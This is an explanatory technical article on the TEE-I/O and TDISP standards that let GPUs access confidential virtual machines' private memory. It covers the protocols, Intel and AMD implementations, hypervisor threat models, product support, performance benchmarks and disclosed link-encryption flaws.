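# TEE-I/O and TDISP: standards for confidential computing on AI accelerators

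## Why confidential virtual machines need trusted devices

TEE-I/O is the general term for letting a hardware device, such as a graphics processor (GPU) or a network card, read and write the private memory of a confidential virtual machine. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operator's software. The main standard is the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), which governs how a device joins and leaves a confidential virtual machine. PCI-SIG, the consortium behind the PCI Express (PCIe) connection between processors and devices, publishes TDISP. Intel implements it in its TDX Connect processor technology, and AMD in SEV-TIO.

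Such a standard is needed when someone runs a program on another party's server. For example, a company might rent cloud servers with GPUs to run a language model and want to keep secret both the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and the text its customers send. Encryption can protect this data on disk and on the network, but processors compute on plaintext. On an ordinary server, the operator's staff, or an intruder with their privileges, can read that plaintext from memory.

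A cloud server typically runs several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. The host software that creates and manages them, called the hypervisor, can read everything in them on an ordinary server. In a confidential virtual machine (confidential VM), the processor encrypts the memory and controls access to it, so the hypervisor cannot read or alter it. The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time. In their survey of Intel's confidential VM technology, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues describe a threat model in which the host platform is untrustworthy or even adversarial.

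The company in the example cannot see for itself whether the server works this way, so it relies on attestation, which is signed evidence that a remote party can check to learn which hardware and software are present. It typically checks this evidence before releasing the key that decrypts the weights.

### The bounce buffer

A confidential VM divides its memory into private and shared parts. Private memory holds the VM's code and secrets, encrypted with the VM's own key. Shared memory is open to the host, and the VM uses it to communicate with the outside. On AMD's processors, a table records who owns each page of memory, according to AMD's white paper on SEV-TIO (AMD, 2023). The processor checks the table before it lets software access a page, and the I/O memory management unit (IOMMU) does the same for devices. The IOMMU, a hardware component, translates the addresses devices use into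 physical addresses and limits each device to the memory it is allowed to access.

Software and devices exchange data in two ways. In direct memory access (DMA), the device reads and writes the computer's memory without the processor copying the data. In memory-mapped I/O (MMIO), software accesses the device's registers and memory through address ranges that the system reserves for them. For example, a GPU's driver writes commands through MMIO, and the GPU then fetches its input by DMA.

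The first generation of confidential VMs did not let devices access private memory. AMD's hardware treated every access by a device as if it came from the host's software. This was prudent because the hypervisor, which a confidential VM does not trust, chooses and configures the VM's devices. *ACAI* (Sridhara, Bertschi et al., 2023) points out that the hypervisor could offer the VM software that imitates a device, or a device that an attacker has compromised. Intel's design, TDX, had a further obstacle, described in a white paper for software developers (Intel, 2022). For an ordinary VM with encrypted memory, the hypervisor writes the key number for each address into the IOMMU's tables. If it did the same for a confidential VM, untrusted software would control how devices use the VM's keys. TDX therefore reserves a set of keys for its own trusted module, but in the first generation that module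 could not manage the IOMMU.

Data has to travel through a bounce buffer instead, an area of shared memory that holds data on its way to or from a device. To send the GPU a block of weights from private memory, the VM encrypts the block in software and copies the result into the buffer. The GPU fetches the encrypted block by DMA, decrypts it in its own memory and computes with it. The hypervisor can read the buffer, but it sees only ciphertext. To return results, the GPU encrypts them and writes them to the buffer, and the VM copies them into private memory and decrypts them.

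With an encrypted disk, this is slow but causes no other problems. The VM encrypts a file, and the disk stores the ciphertext and later returns it unchanged, without ever needing the key. Similarly, a network card can pass data along without a key, because the VM and the computer at the other end encrypt it with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that secures web traffic.

A GPU has to compute on a confidential VM's data, so it needs the plaintext and therefore a key. The VM then needs some reason to believe that whatever holds the key is a genuine GPU with sound firmware (the built-in software that runs a device), and that the GPU keeps the data away from the hypervisor and other customers. The driver's commands also need protection, because without private MMIO the host can see them. The VM and the GPU must use the same encryption scheme, which according to Sridhara and colleagues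 means changing applications, drivers and the code on the device. Nvidia's Hopper GPUs show that a device can have its own TEE, but a confidential VM could still communicate with them only through software encryption and extra copies of the data.

### Direct access

With TEE-I/O, the GPU reads the block of weights directly from the VM's private memory, so the VM's software doesn't have to copy or encrypt it. Intel (2025) describes the process in its architecture specification for TDX Connect. The VM gives the GPU the block's address, and the GPU sends a read request over an encrypted link, with one bit set to mark it as trusted traffic. The root port, at the processor's end of the link, decrypts and authenticates the request. The IOMMU then looks up which VM the GPU belongs to and checks whether that VM has granted it access. If it has, the hardware decrypts the block as it leaves memory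 and encrypts it again for the link, and the GPU decrypts it on arrival.

Sridhara and colleagues counted three copies of the data and four rounds of encryption or decryption, two of them in software, for each transfer through encrypted shared memory. For direct access, they counted one copy and two rounds, both in hardware that can keep up with the link's speed. Their design provides direct access through a different mechanism from TDISP and uses a simulated Arm processor, so the counts compare the two kinds of transfer and do not describe a TDISP product.

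A GPU that can directly read and write a VM's private memory can also leak or corrupt it, a risk that the bounce buffer did not carry. Intel and AMD therefore require the VM to accept each device explicitly and do not let the hypervisor do so on its behalf.

### Three protocols and four roles

To make that decision, the VM has to check that the device is genuine, that no one can read or alter the traffic on the way, and that the hypervisor has configured the device properly and cannot change the configuration afterwards. Under the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF, the device identifies itself with its manufacturer's certificates, presents signed measurements of its firmware, and sets up an encrypted session with the host. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), a feature of PCIe, encrypts and authenticates the packets that cross the link. TDISP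 freezes the device's settings while the VM inspects them, then starts the device and eventually stops it.

The protocols depend on one another because the SPDM session carries both the IDE keys and the TDISP commands. The catalogue entry in PCI-SIG's *Specifications* therefore describes TDISP more broadly, as an architecture that covers the trust relationship, link security, and how devices are attached and detached.

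A proven identity and an encrypted link are not enough, because the hypervisor still decides where a device's registers appear in the VM's address space. According to AMD, the hypervisor could misuse this control by mapping the address ranges in the wrong order, leaving gaps between them, or mapping them to a different device. A secret that the VM writes to an address meant for the GPU's memory could then go somewhere else, even if the GPU is genuine. TDISP requires the device to report its ranges, and the VM compares that report with the hypervisor's mapping.

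The TDISP specification divides the work among four roles, which Intel and AMD fill differently on the host.

| Role | What it does | Intel | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential VM (TVM in the specification) | Inspects the device and accepts or refuses it | Trust domain | SEV-SNP guest |
| TEE device interface (TDI) | Serves one confidential VM as its share of the device | Often a virtual function | Often a virtual function |
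| TEE security manager (TSM) | Controls the host's side of the link and the device's access to private memory | TDX module, with support in the processor's PCIe hardware | AMD Secure Processor |
| Device security manager (DSM) | Enforces TDISP inside the device | Part of the device | Part of the device |

A virtual function is a slice of a device that behaves like a separate device, so one physical card can serve several VMs. A confidential VM may accept several TDIs, but each TDI belongs to at most one VM. The hypervisor keeps the physical function, which it uses to manage the whole card and create virtual functions. As Solomon explains in *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* (2023), TDISP forbids the physical function from interfering with the confidentiality or integrity of the virtual functions.

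The hypervisor carries messages between the TSM and the DSM because it controls the mailbox registers through which a PCIe device receives them. Once the two managers have set up their SPDM session, the hypervisor can delay or discard a message but cannot read it or change it undetected.

### Threat model

The hypervisor is the main adversary. The VM's owner also has no reason to trust the other virtual machines on the server, the other devices plugged into it, or the PCIe switches between the processor and the GPU. IDE can protect traffic all the way from the root port to the device. Intel uses only this end-to-end form, so switches forward packets they cannot decrypt. A rogue device that tries to impersonate the GPU fails because it lacks the keys.

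An attacker may also have physical access to the link. Solomon, writing for the chip-design supplier Synopsys, links this concern to the move to the cloud. When companies ran their own data centres with their own employees, few expected someone to open a running server and attach a logic analyser to it. A tenant whose data sits in a shared data centre on another continent has less reason to be confident of that. IDE protects against such probing and against malicious hardware on the path, including interposer cards, which fit between a device and its slot, though an attacker there can still record ciphertext.

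The owner of the VM still has to trust the makers of the processor and the device, as well as the firmware of both. A certificate shows who made a GPU, and a measurement shows which firmware it runs, but neither shows that the firmware is free of flaws. Sridhara and colleagues make further assumptions for their own design that a tenant should keep in mind for any similar system. They trust the guest operating system, the drivers and the programs on the accelerator, assume that a physical attacker cannot read the accelerator's own memory, and leave side channels, which leak secrets through such things as timing, to separate defences.

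None of this guarantees that the VM will keep running. Intel's security specification for Linux guests places denial of service outside the threat model, because the hypervisor controls the VM's resources and can withhold them. Under both TDX Connect and SEV-TIO, the hypervisor can also take a device away from a VM at any time without the VM's approval. Cloud operators need this ability to recover hardware from a VM that has crashed or is misbehaving. TDISP requires the device to erase the VM's private data before returning to the unlocked state, in which the hypervisor can assign it to another VM. A hostile operator can therefore interrupt the company's model, but the interruption should not expose the weights.

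### History of the standards

PCI-SIG amends its specifications through engineering change notices, which it later merges into new versions of the base specification. PCI-SIG dates the notice that defined the mailbox for SPDM messages to March 2020. The IDE notice came next. Solomon dates it to late 2021, while Intel, in its reference list for TDX Connect, dates revision A to January 2022 and the TDISP notice to August 2022. Solomon says the work had taken almost two years by then. PCI-SIG files the TDISP notice under the 5.x generation of PCIe.

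AMD and Intel helped write TDISP, together with other hardware companies, and began publishing their plans at about the same time as the notice. Intel published its paper for software developers in September 2022, and AMD published its paper on SEV-TIO in March 2023.

TDISP entered the base specification in version 6.1, as section 11, according to a Linux kernel patch titled *PCI/TSM*. Intel's *TDX Guest Hypervisor Communication Interface* (2026) dates the later version 6.2 to January 2024. PCI-SIG released version 7.0 in June 2025, which also has a chapter on TDISP, according to a later round of the *PCI/TSM* patches (Williams, 2025). The protocol extends beyond Intel and AMD processors. The earlier patch also lists Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture and RISC-V's CoVE among the technologies whose private memory a TDISP device could reach.

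## Admitting an accelerator to a confidential virtual machine, step by step

To give a confidential VM a GPU, the host first connects to the whole card by checking that it supports TDISP, opening an SPDM session and encrypting the link. The host then binds one of the card's interfaces to the VM. Binding locks the interface's settings so that the VM can inspect them, and the interface starts only if the VM accepts it. All interfaces on a card share the same connection, but the host binds each one separately, so one tenant can inspect its share of a GPU while another tenant is already using another share.

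### Finding the device

The hypervisor reads each PCIe device's capability registers, which show whether the device supports TDISP. A GPU without that support can still serve the VM through the bounce buffer, but the remaining steps don't apply to it.

To prepare an Intel processor, the hypervisor checks that the TDX module offers TDX Connect, then enables it with the command TDH.IOMMU.SETUP for the part of the processor that serves the GPU's slot. (Intel's commands for the hypervisor begin with TDH, and those for the VM with TDG.) After that, according to Intel, only the TDX module can change the root port's security settings and certain IOMMU registers. Without this restriction, the hypervisor could reroute the GPU's traffic after the VM had accepted the GPU. To regain control, the hypervisor must unbind every interface and disconnect every TDISP device served by that part of the processor.

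### Opening the SPDM session

The TSM on the host starts the SPDM exchange, and the DSM on the GPU responds. They agree on a protocol version and algorithms, and the GPU sends its certificate chain. After a key exchange, the GPU sends signed measurements of its firmware, and the two sides agree on a TDISP version. TDX Connect encrypts the session with AES-256-GCM, which also attaches a tag to each message so that the receiver can detect any alteration.

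In SPDM, the requester starts the exchange and the responder answers. AMD's white paper says that the AMD Secure Processor implements a responder, but the paper also describes the processor building requests and receiving the device's responses, which makes it the requester.

The hypervisor relays the messages. On Intel, it calls TDH.SPDM.CONNECT, and the TDX module writes a request into a buffer and returns a status code indicating that the request needs to be delivered. The hypervisor copies the request into the GPU's mailbox, collects the response and calls the command again with it. The loop repeats until the command returns success or an error. AMD's design uses the same kind of loop, and the host software does not have to identify in advance which commands will produce messages.

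According to Intel's (2025) draft command reference for TDX Connect, the command ends with the error TDX_SPDM_INVALID_MESSAGE if a response fails decryption or its integrity check, or is not the one the module expected. If the hypervisor drops messages, the session never opens. Neither failure exposes the VM's data, because the GPU does not have any yet.

A successful session shows only that the device at the other end holds the private key for the certificate it presented. An attacker can create a certificate too, so this does not prove that the GPU is genuine. The VM has to decide later whether it trusts the manufacturer named in the certificate chain. Until then, the TDX module stores a 48-byte fingerprint (a SHA-384 digest) of the certificates, measurements and session details. It gives the full data to the hypervisor, which can keep a copy for any VM that later requests the GPU.

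### Encrypting the link

IDE offers two kinds of encrypted stream. A link stream protects traffic between two directly connected ports. If a switch sits between the processor and the GPU, it has to decrypt and re-encrypt each packet, so the VM's owner would have to trust the switch. Intel and AMD both use selective streams, which run from the root port to the GPU, so the switch needs no key.

The TDX module generates random 256-bit keys, programs them into the root port and sends them to the GPU through the SPDM session. It uses separate keys for each direction and for three kinds of packet: requests that need no reply (such as memory writes), requests that need one (such as reads), and replies. The module can also replace the keys while the GPU is working. It loads a second set at both ends, waits for the GPU to confirm it, then switches to the new set.

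IDE encrypts packets with AES-GCM, so the receiver can detect any alteration. Both ends also count the packets and use the count in each packet's encryption. If an attacker resends a valid packet recorded earlier, the receiver's count will have increased and the packet's authentication tag will no longer match.

All the interfaces on a card share one stream by default, so this encryption does not separate tenants from each other. The processor instead relies on two fields in each packet: the T bit, which marks trusted traffic, and the requester ID, which shows which interface sent the packet. Nobody along the path can alter these fields undetected, but the GPU fills them in, so the VM depends on the GPU's firmware to label packets correctly. This is one reason to check the firmware before accepting the device.

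If the stream is missing or blocked, the TDX module will not bind any interface that would use it. After a link or encryption error, the hypervisor may have to disconnect the GPU and set up new keys.

### Locking the interface

The hypervisor may not have information on whether the VM's operating system supports TDISP, so on Intel it first assigns the interface as an ordinary, unprotected device. The VM detects the TDISP support and requests that the hypervisor bind the interface. The hypervisor calls TDH.TDI.BIND, and the TDX module sends the GPU a LOCK_INTERFACE_REQUEST. The DSM checks that the settings meet TDISP's security requirements before it locks the interface.

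The DSM keeps a separate state for each interface:

| State | What it permits | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| CONFIG_UNLOCKED | The hypervisor can change any setting. The interface cannot reach private memory. | LOCK_INTERFACE_REQUEST leads to CONFIG_LOCKED. |
| CONFIG_LOCKED | The VM inspects the settings. The interface cannot perform DMA. | START_INTERFACE_REQUEST leads to RUN, STOP_INTERFACE_REQUEST to CONFIG_UNLOCKED, and a forbidden change to ERROR. |
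| RUN | The VM and the interface exchange private data. The settings stay locked. | STOP_INTERFACE_REQUEST leads to CONFIG_UNLOCKED, and a security violation to ERROR. |
| ERROR | The interface rejects the VM's memory requests and must not reveal its data. | STOP_INTERFACE_REQUEST leads to CONFIG_UNLOCKED. |

A fourth message, GET_DEVICE_INTERFACE_REPORT, returns the locked configuration without changing the state. To get back to RUN, an interface in ERROR must first return to CONFIG_UNLOCKED, where the host can lock it again for a new inspection.

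The TDX module tracks three intermediate steps between CONFIG_LOCKED and RUN: the interface report arrives, the VM validates the evidence, and the VM authorises the start. It sends START_INTERFACE_REQUEST only after that authorisation, so the hypervisor cannot start the GPU on its own.

If binding fails partway, the interface's lock state becomes unknown to the TDX module, so the hypervisor must query the interface's state or stop the interface before trying again. The module also rejects an interface whose report lists capabilities the module cannot secure.

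### Checking the evidence

The VM now examines the GPU's certificate chain, its firmware measurements and the interface report. It can do this itself or delegate the work to a remote verifier.

The certificate chain typically begins with the manufacturer's root certificate, which certifies an intermediate certificate, which certifies the GPU's own key. The VM starts from a root it already trusts and checks each signature in turn. Software imitating a GPU fails this check, even if it successfully opened an SPDM session.

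The measurements include digests of the firmware loaded on the GPU. The verifier compares them with reference values. For Nvidia's GPUs, these values come in a Reference Integrity Manifest, according to the security study *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). A genuine GPU can still fail this check, for example because it runs an old firmware version that the VM's owner no longer accepts.

TDX Connect gives the VM the full signed record of the measurement exchange, not just the measurements. This matters because, according to Intel's specification, a small, well-protected component of the device may hold the signing key while a larger one runs the SPDM session. If the VM relied on the session alone, the larger component could invent measurements, but it cannot forge the signature. The signature also lets a remote verifier check the record without a separate secure channel to the host.

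The interface report lists the GPU's MMIO ranges, which the VM compares with the hypervisor's mapping, and the security attributes of each range.

On Intel, the untrusted hypervisor delivers this evidence to the VM. The VM computes SHA-384 digests of the device information and the interface report, then passes the digests to the TDX module with TDG.TDI.VALIDATE. The module compares them with the digests it stored earlier and returns an error if the hypervisor changed any of the data. On AMD, the VM retrieves the evidence through an interface that the Secure Processor provides.

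Intel's command names are not yet stable. The June 2025 architecture specification uses both TDG.TDI.VALIDATE and TDG.TDI.ACCEPT for the validation command, and TDH.TDI.UNBIND for detaching interfaces. In its February 2026 draft of the guest-hypervisor interface, Intel (2026) uses only TDG.TDI.VALIDATE for validation, and TDH.TDI.STOP for detaching. The names may change again, since Intel's documentation page lists a September 2026 command specification for a "simplified" TDX Connect architecture.

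#### Why locking comes first

The VM inspects the interface only after it is locked. Otherwise, the hypervisor could present a correct configuration, wait for the VM to approve it and then change it before the GPU started. After locking, any change that affects security either fails or moves the interface to ERROR, so the GPU runs only with the configuration the VM approved.

#### When the VM needs a fresh nonce

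Locking freezes the interface's settings, but the measurements may predate the lock. The GPU signed them when the host opened the SPDM session, possibly long before the VM existed, and the hypervisor has kept a copy since. If the GPU has received new firmware in the meantime, the copy describes the old version.

To get current measurements, the VM sends a nonce (a random 32-byte number), and the GPU signs new measurements together with it, so an old recording cannot contain the new nonce. In Intel's 2026 draft, the VM first sends a nonce of zero to get the original data for comparison with the stored digest. If the GPU supports firmware updates while in use and the VM needs current information, the VM then asks again with a random nonce. The TDX module does not update its digest for this second answer, so the VM must verify the signature itself and check that the device certificate has not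 changed. Only the measurements and the certificate tied to the current firmware may differ.

The VM can also require a GPU that blocks firmware updates while its interface is locked. The hypervisor can set the NO_FW_UPDATE flag when it locks the interface, and the GPU must then reject new firmware until the host unlocks it. The flag appears in the interface report, so the VM can reject a GPU that lacks it. With the flag set, however, the hypervisor must detach the GPU from its VMs for every update. If a device updates its firmware without ending the SPDM session, Intel requires it to report the firmware's security version numbers and reject any downgrade.

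### Accepting the mappings and starting the GPU

The VM still has to open its private memory to the GPU and confirm where the GPU's registers are. On Intel, the hypervisor prepares both mappings, but the TDX module marks them as pending, and they have no effect until the VM activates them with TDG.DMAR.ACCEPT for DMA and TDG.MMIO.ACCEPT for MMIO. The module allows DMA only if the interface belongs to this VM and the VM has validated it.

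Intel's IOMMU has a second set of DMA tables for trusted traffic. When a packet arrives with the T bit set, the IOMMU uses the tables that the TDX module controls; otherwise it uses the hypervisor's. The trusted tables lead to the same page tables that the processor uses for the VM's private memory. The GPU and the VM's software therefore always reach the same memory at a given address, and the hypervisor cannot redirect the GPU to other memory.

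AMD leaves more of the address translation to the hypervisor and checks the result. The IOMMU looks up the requester ID in the Secure Device Table, which only the Secure Processor can write, to find which VM the interface belongs to. It then translates the address and checks the ownership table to see whether that VM owns the resulting page. If the hypervisor's tables lead to another VM's page, the check fails. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's confidential VMs, adds that the VM's attestation report shows a remote party whether Trusted I/O is present.

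AMD uses a "Validated" bit in the ownership table for MMIO. A VM can normally set this bit for its data pages, but not for a device's registers. For those, the VM compares the hypervisor's mapping with the interface report, then sends the Secure Processor a request to set the bit. If the hypervisor later changes the entry for that page, the bit clears, and the VM's next access causes an exception.

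AMD and Intel also differ in how they clear old address translations. The IOMMU caches recent translations, and an outdated one could let the GPU keep using memory that the VM has since released. AMD requires the VM to use a virtual IOMMU, an interface for sending commands directly to the hardware, so the VM can clear the cache without relying on the hypervisor. The hypervisor still assigns the virtual IOMMU, so the VM binds and checks it much as it does the GPU. On Intel, the hypervisor requests the clearing through the TDX module, which does not let the hypervisor remove a private page until the hardware has finished.

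On Intel, once the mappings are in place, the VM authorises the start with TDG.TDI.START and asks the hypervisor to proceed. The hypervisor calls TDH.TDI.START, the TDX module sends START_INTERFACE_REQUEST, and the GPU enters RUN. The VM then reads the state with TDG.TDI.RD. If the hypervisor ignored the request, the state is not RUN and the VM should not use the GPU.

According to AMD's white paper, after the GPU enters RUN, the VM must still ask the Secure Processor to fill in the remaining fields of the Secure Device Table entry, such as the location of the VM's page tables. The GPU cannot reach the private memory that the VM has granted it until this is done. In *coco/sev-guest*, a set of proposed Linux patches for AMD guests (Kardashevskiy, 2026), the VM sends requests that configure MMIO and DMA to the Secure Processor's firmware over a secure channel, and asks the hypervisor to bind,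 start or stop the interface.

A reading of RUN confirms that the GPU started, but not that it is still running properly. The TDX module updates its record only when the GPU answers a TDISP message, and the GPU can enter ERROR at any time. Intel leaves it to each device's manufacturer to define how the VM learns of such an error.

### Example: the hypervisor moves an address range

Suppose the GPU's registers occupy 16 MB of the server's physical address space, starting at 512 GB. The GPU stores this starting address in a base address register, which the hypervisor can write to. A hostile hypervisor waits until the interface has locked, then changes the starting address to 768 GB. The aim is to put a device the hypervisor controls at the old address, where that device might receive commands meant for the GPU.

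The DSM detects this. TDISP lists reprogramming a base address register among the changes that move a locked or running interface to ERROR. If the VM is still inspecting the GPU, the interface can no longer enter RUN. If the GPU is already running, it rejects the VM's further memory requests. In both cases, the VM can request the GPU again, but the host has to unbind it and repeat the binding from the start.

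If the hypervisor makes the same change before locking, the DSM allows it, because the hypervisor may choose any location at that stage. An attack then requires the hypervisor to map the VM's pages somewhere other than the GPU's registers, for example to 512 GB when the registers are at 768 GB. On Intel, the VM calls TDG.MMIO.ACCEPT for each page with the VM's own address for the page and the page's offset, taken from the interface report. The TDX module detects the mismatch and returns an error. On AMD, the VM compares the report with the hypervisor's mapping before it requests the Validated bit.

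The hypervisor could also try to change the VM's page mapping after the VM has accepted it. The GPU cannot detect this, because the change happens on the host. On Intel, the hypervisor can change private mappings only through the TDX module, which tracks which interface owns each MMIO page. On AMD, the VM's next access causes an exception, because the VM never validated the page the address now maps to.

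### Removing the GPU

Either the VM or the hypervisor can begin removing the GPU from the VM. On Intel, the hypervisor calls TDH.TDI.STOP, and the TDX module sends STOP_INTERFACE_REQUEST. The GPU finishes or discards its outstanding traffic, erases the VM's private data and returns to CONFIG_UNLOCKED. The hypervisor must then remove the MMIO mappings before the DMA mappings, so that it cannot cut off the GPU's memory access without the VM noticing.

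When the VM requests the GPU's removal, it must not rely on the hypervisor's report that the GPU is gone. Suppose the VM has used a block of private memory to send data to the GPU and now wants to store a secret key there. If the hypervisor falsely reports success, the GPU can still read or overwrite the key. The VM therefore reads the interface's state from the TDX module with TDG.TDI.RD before it reuses the memory. If the call succeeds, the interface is still bound. An error such as TDX_TDIMT_NOT_PRESENT, which means that the module no longer has a record of the interface, shows that the interface is no longer bound.

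A GPU may also hang or disappear from the server. AMD's unbinding procedure frees the host's resources even if neither the GPU nor the VM responds. Intel lets the hypervisor abort the SPDM session, but the TDX module keeps the interface's record until the hypervisor has blocked the encrypted stream. An unresponsive GPU cannot confirm that it erased the VM's data, so these measures protect the VM's memory on the host but not any data left on the card.

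Once no VM is using any of the GPU's interfaces, the hypervisor can end the encrypted stream and the SPDM session. It can then update the firmware and reconnect to the GPU, which produces new measurements for the next tenant to check.

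## Judging a deployment: product support, cost and known flaws

A cloud provider's "confidential GPU" may use a bounce buffer instead of TDISP, as Nvidia's Hopper does. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes both this method and direct access through TDISP and IDE. Direct access requires the processor and the GPU to support both protocols, and any PCIe switch between them to let IDE traffic through.

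A valid attestation report from the GPU does not prove that TDISP is in use, because Nvidia's GPUs also produce one in bounce-buffer mode. In that mode, Nvidia's driver inside the VM opens the SPDM session with the GPU and derives the keys for each transfer from that session. With TDISP, the TSM opens the session, so evidence that TDISP is in use has to come from the processor's side. On Intel processors, the VM can query the TDX module to check whether the GPU's interface is in the RUN state.

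### Which products use TDISP

"Support" can mean that a company has announced a feature, that it sells hardware capable of it, or that customers can turn it on. For TDISP, these three levels of support still differed widely in 2026.

| Product | Announced | Shipping | Enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | TDISP, given a compatible processor, firmware and driver | GPUs on sale | Bounce buffer only, as of June 2026 |
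| Nvidia Rubin | Confidential computing across a whole rack | In production in 2026 | Bounce buffer in the version with Xeon 6 processors |
| Intel Xeon 6 | TDX Connect | Hardware support in many models | Still a preview in early 2026 |
| AMD EPYC | SEV-TIO | IDE in the 9005 series | Link encryption in Linux; patches for guests still proposals in 2026 |
| Linux | TDISP support in stages | Link encryption and device authentication since version 6.19 | No complete TDISP procedure in 6.19 |

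Nertney and Mandakolathur are inconsistent about Blackwell. They list TDISP as an alternative to the bounce buffer, but later write that systems can use it "in the future". Nvidia's release notes from the same month, August 2025, list a bounce buffer for every supported mode (Nvidia, 2025). Driver 590 still offered only the bounce buffer, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. Asad and Grunseid (2026) used the newer driver 595, but wrote in June in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the hardware and driver support needed for TDISP was not yet shipping on their system.

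Nvidia has extended the bounce-buffer mode. In August 2025, a confidential VM could have only one Blackwell GPU. Nvidia's *Release Notes* for its confidential container software list VMs with several B200 or B300 GPUs, as long as a single VM gets all the GPUs in the server.

Rubin, Blackwell's successor, comes in versions that connect the processor and the GPU differently. The DGX Rubin NVL8 uses Xeon 6 processors and an "Encrypted Bounce Buffer", according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 6 selected as host CPU for Nvidia DGX Rubin NVL8*. In the larger Vera Rubin NVL72, NVLink-C2C connects Nvidia's Vera processor to the GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. TDISP and IDE are PCIe protocols, so a customer would have to judge NVLink-C2C by other evidence. Nvidia announced confidential computing for the NVL72 in January 2026, and CRN Asia's *Nvidia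 touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners' systems were due in the second half of the year.

In 2025, Intel employee AnandP announced processor support in *Announcing Intel® TDX Connect Support on Intel® Xeon® 6*, but expected the host software and devices to be ready only later that year. Microsoft committed to TDX Connect for future Azure VMs and described the work as in early development. At Nvidia's GTC conference in 2026, Intel was still demonstrating "a preview".

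Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, was the first version with PCIe link encryption and device authentication, and AMD's SEV-TIO was the first technology to use them. These functions operate between the host and a card. The kernel's developers left binding an interface to a VM, and letting the VM inspect that interface, for later versions. Kardashevskiy's patches for AMD guests are part of that later work.

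An AMD Instinct accelerator needs its own DSM to be a TDISP device, even when the host is an EPYC processor with SEV-TIO. Customers considering Instinct or Google's TPU 8tx should ask the provider to show an interface that a confidential VM has locked, inspected and started, or to explain what protects the connection instead.

### What protection costs

Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead of bounce-buffer mode on a server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload with TDX and the GPU's confidential mode on, then with both off, using the same GPUs and disks. The results therefore combine the overhead of protecting the processor with that of protecting the GPU. Both work for Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in showing that the overhead is low.

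| Workload | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, tuned software | Under 1% of throughput |
| Inference on four GPUs, tuned software | About 1.5% of throughput |
| Inference on eight GPUs, tuned software | About 3% of throughput |
| Inference on one GPU, stock software | 34 to 39% of throughput |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13% more time per step |

Some of their detailed results are worse than these headline figures. On one tuned GPU, the worst of ten combinations of input and output length lost 6.5%. Training with 8-bit numbers took 24% longer, so they recommend 16-bit numbers for confidential training.

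Most of the loss with stock software comes from waiting for data to be copied. After each step of generating text, the serving software copies the new tokens from the GPU to the VM. Normally the GPU starts the next step during the copy, but in confidential mode the copy goes through the bounce buffer and the software waits for it to finish before starting the next step. With 64 simultaneous requests, the GPU was busy 57% of the time, compared with 74% without protection. Asad and Grunseid removed almost all of this loss by moving the copying to a separate thread.

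Each command to the GPU also takes about 12 microseconds longer, because the driver and the GPU encrypt the channel that carries it. In one test, a generation step required about 185 commands, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the commands as a "CUDA graph" and submitting them together. In a synthetic test, a full graph reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

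A deployment with several GPUs must also protect traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs. A reply in an Nvidia forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, promised that Blackwell's encryption hardware would prevent any loss of performance. Asad and Grunseid measured 11 to 18% less bandwidth for direct transfers. They put the loss for collective operations, in which all the GPUs combine their results, at about 10%. However, the bandwidths they list for one such operation, 185 GB/s without protection and 156 GB/s with it, work out to a loss of about 16%.

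The slowdown depends on how much a service's GPUs communicate. A large model on eight GPUs lost 14% of its throughput when it generated 256 tokens per request. At 2,048 tokens, it lost 1% in the same series of tests and about 3% in repeated runs. The GPUs exchange the most data while processing the prompt, and a longer answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. A service that reads long documents and returns one-word classifications is therefore likely to have a higher overhead than the headline figure.

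#### Example: loading 160 GB of weights

Loading 160 GB of weights onto one B200 without protection would take about 3 seconds at the 51.6 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid measured from the VM to the GPU. They report two rates for protected transfers without reconciling them. Loading would take about 16 seconds at 10.2 GB/s and about 46 seconds at 3.5 GB/s. All three times assume that the disk can supply the data fast enough.

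The encryption is slow because Nvidia's software uses only one processor core at a time for each GPU. Adding threads did not help, and with 16 the rate fell to 5.4 GB/s. The delay matters little to a service that loads a model once and runs it for weeks, but more to a provider that often swaps models or moves stored conversation data between the GPU and the VM's memory.

#### What TDISP could change

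The benchmark did not include TDISP, but its results suggest where direct access would save time. The largest saving should be in transfers between the VM and the GPU. The hardware would encrypt the link, so the processor core would no longer limit the transfer rate, and loading could take closer to 3 seconds than 16. Copying new tokens back to the VM should no longer stall the GPU, even with stock software. Asad and Grunseid also expect TDISP to allow direct transfers between a GPU and a network card, which Nvidia's confidential mode currently blocks.

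The time TDISP would save on individual commands is harder to predict. It would let the driver send commands without encrypting them in software, but part of the delay may come from the GPU's own firmware and access checks.

TDISP would not remove the slowdown from encrypting NVLink traffic, because that traffic doesn't cross the PCIe link. Asad and Grunseid attribute all of the slowdown in training to NVLink encryption, along with most of the slowdown that remains in multi-GPU inference after tuning. For a company that has already tuned its software, TDISP would therefore improve loading times and security more than throughput.

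### Flaws in link encryption

In December 2025, PCI-SIG disclosed three flaws in the IDE specification, which Intel employees had found. Each can lead a receiver to accept stale or incorrect data even though IDE authenticates every packet:

- CVE-2025-9612: the receiver may fail to notice that packets have arrived in a forbidden order.
- CVE-2025-9613: after a request times out, the receiver may match the wrong reply to a later request.
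- CVE-2025-9614: after a change of keys or a reassignment of the stream, the receiver may still process old packets.

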